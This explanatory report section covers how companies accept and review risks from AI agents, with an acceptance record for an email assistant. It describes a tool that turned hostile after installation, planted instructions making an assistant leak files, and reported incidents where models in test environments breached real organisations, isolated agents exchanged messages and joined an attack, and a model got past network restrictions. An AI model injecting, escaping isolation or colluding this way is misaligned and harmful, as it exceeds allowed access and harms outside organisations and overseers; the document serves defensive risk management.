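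Relaxing controls is sometimes justified. A developer that removes an approval step after skilled attackers have failed to exploit its absence has a reason that other people can check, unlike a company that removes the step because employees found it tedious and nothing had gone wrong. The resulting settings may be identical, so the owner needs to record the reason for each change.

The system can also change without anyone revisiting the decision about it. According to the NSA, an approved tool can often gain new abilities or access to more data without new approval. In the WhatsApp demonstration, the malicious tool had a harmless description when the user installed it and switched to a hostile one after its second use. Anyone who reviewed the tool at installation would have correctly approved it without learning what it would do later.

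### Test environments that were not isolated

AI developers let models attempt cyberattacks in test environments to find out how dangerous the models are. The risk is acceptable on the assumption that the model can't reach any real computer. In July 2026, it emerged that this assumption had failed at two leading developers.

Anadolu Agency reported that month that three of Anthropic's models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests. The earliest test dated from April, about three months before Anthropic disclosed them on 30 July. One of the models had made a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems. At OpenAI, agents in a cyber evaluation broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, investigated the incident. In August it reported that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other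 had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

Isolation works regardless of how the model behaves, provided it is set up correctly. A misconfigured network looks the same as a correct one until something inside it attempts an outside connection. If weak models never attempt one, the mistake will go undiscovered for years, until a more capable model finds it. Engineers can check beforehand by running an ordinary program inside the test environment that tries to contact an outside address. If it succeeds, they shouldn't start the test. This check would probably catch a plain misconfiguration, but not an unknown flaw that only a very capable model would discover.

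Both developers reconsidered their decisions after the incidents. Anthropic wrote in August that it had halted external cyber evaluations and had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks. One of its models got past network restrictions on 20 September, after that pause, so a single review had not been enough to make the assumption safe.

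The email assistant depends on similar assumptions. Its owner puts the largest possible loss at £200,000 because the mail server blocks unknown addresses and the assistant can't open the payroll. If an administrator loosens the mail rule to fix a delivery problem and forgets to restore it, that figure becomes wrong even though the assistant hasn't changed. To detect this, the company can send a harmless message from the assistant's account every week to an address the rule should block, and alert somebody if it arrives.

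### An acceptance record for the email assistant

The record below is for a company that lets its assistant read outside mail, search most of its files and answer known suppliers without supervision. The amounts come from the running example. Each assumption has a test beside it, because without one the company would get no warning if the assumption failed. The events that reopen the decision include improvements as well as setbacks, because a better defence might let the company remove restrictions or choose a safer product.

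The entry for what happens on the expiry date is probably the most important. If the assistant keeps all its powers until somebody objects, a busy owner will let the date pass and the acceptance will become permanent. In this record, the assistant loses the power to send mail unless the owner signs again, so anyone who wants it to keep that power has to argue for renewal.

| Entry | What the company records |
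|---|---|
| Risk accepted | A planted instruction makes the assistant disclose files that it can search, or give an employee false information. The acceptance covers only the model version, tools and safeguards listed in an attached inventory. |
| Owner | The head of operations, by name, with a named deputy. If the owner leaves, the successor must sign within 30 days. |
| Reason | The assistant saves £60,000 of staff time a year. The worst leak would cost the company about £200,000, which it could survive. The assistant is worth having if leaks happen less than about three times in ten years. Nobody knows the true rate. |
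| Assumption 1 | The mail server blocks messages from the assistant to unknown addresses. Test: a harmless message to such an address every week. |
| Assumption 2 | The assistant can't open the payroll or the most sensitive contracts. Test: an attempt to open one of each every week, and after any change to permissions. |
| Assumption 3 | The model and tools are the ones in the inventory. Test: a daily automatic comparison, including the tools' descriptions. |
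| Who is exposed | The company, and suppliers whose invoices and bank details are in the files. The company has told the suppliers that an AI system reads these files, and has agreed to cover their losses from a leak. |
| What suppliers have promised | The assistant's supplier will repair any flaw that gets mail past the rule. Neither it nor the model's developer promises that the model will ignore planted instructions. |
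| Detection | A named member of the security team reviews blocked messages and unusual searches each working day. Employees report suspicious mail even when the rule stopped the attack. The company keeps logs for 12 months. |
| Recovery | Any manager on duty may switch the assistant off, and staff then answer the mail. Engineers cancel its credentials and delete every memory that came from the hostile sender. The company tells affected suppliers within one working day. |
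| Expiry | 31 March 2027. Without a new signature, the assistant may only draft replies for an employee to send. |
| Events that reopen the decision sooner | A failed test of any assumption; a new model, tool or type of file; a leak at another customer of the same product; a published attack that works against it; a supplier that narrows its promises; or a model that keeps outside text from acting as instructions, still does its ordinary work, and withstands skilled attackers who know its design. |
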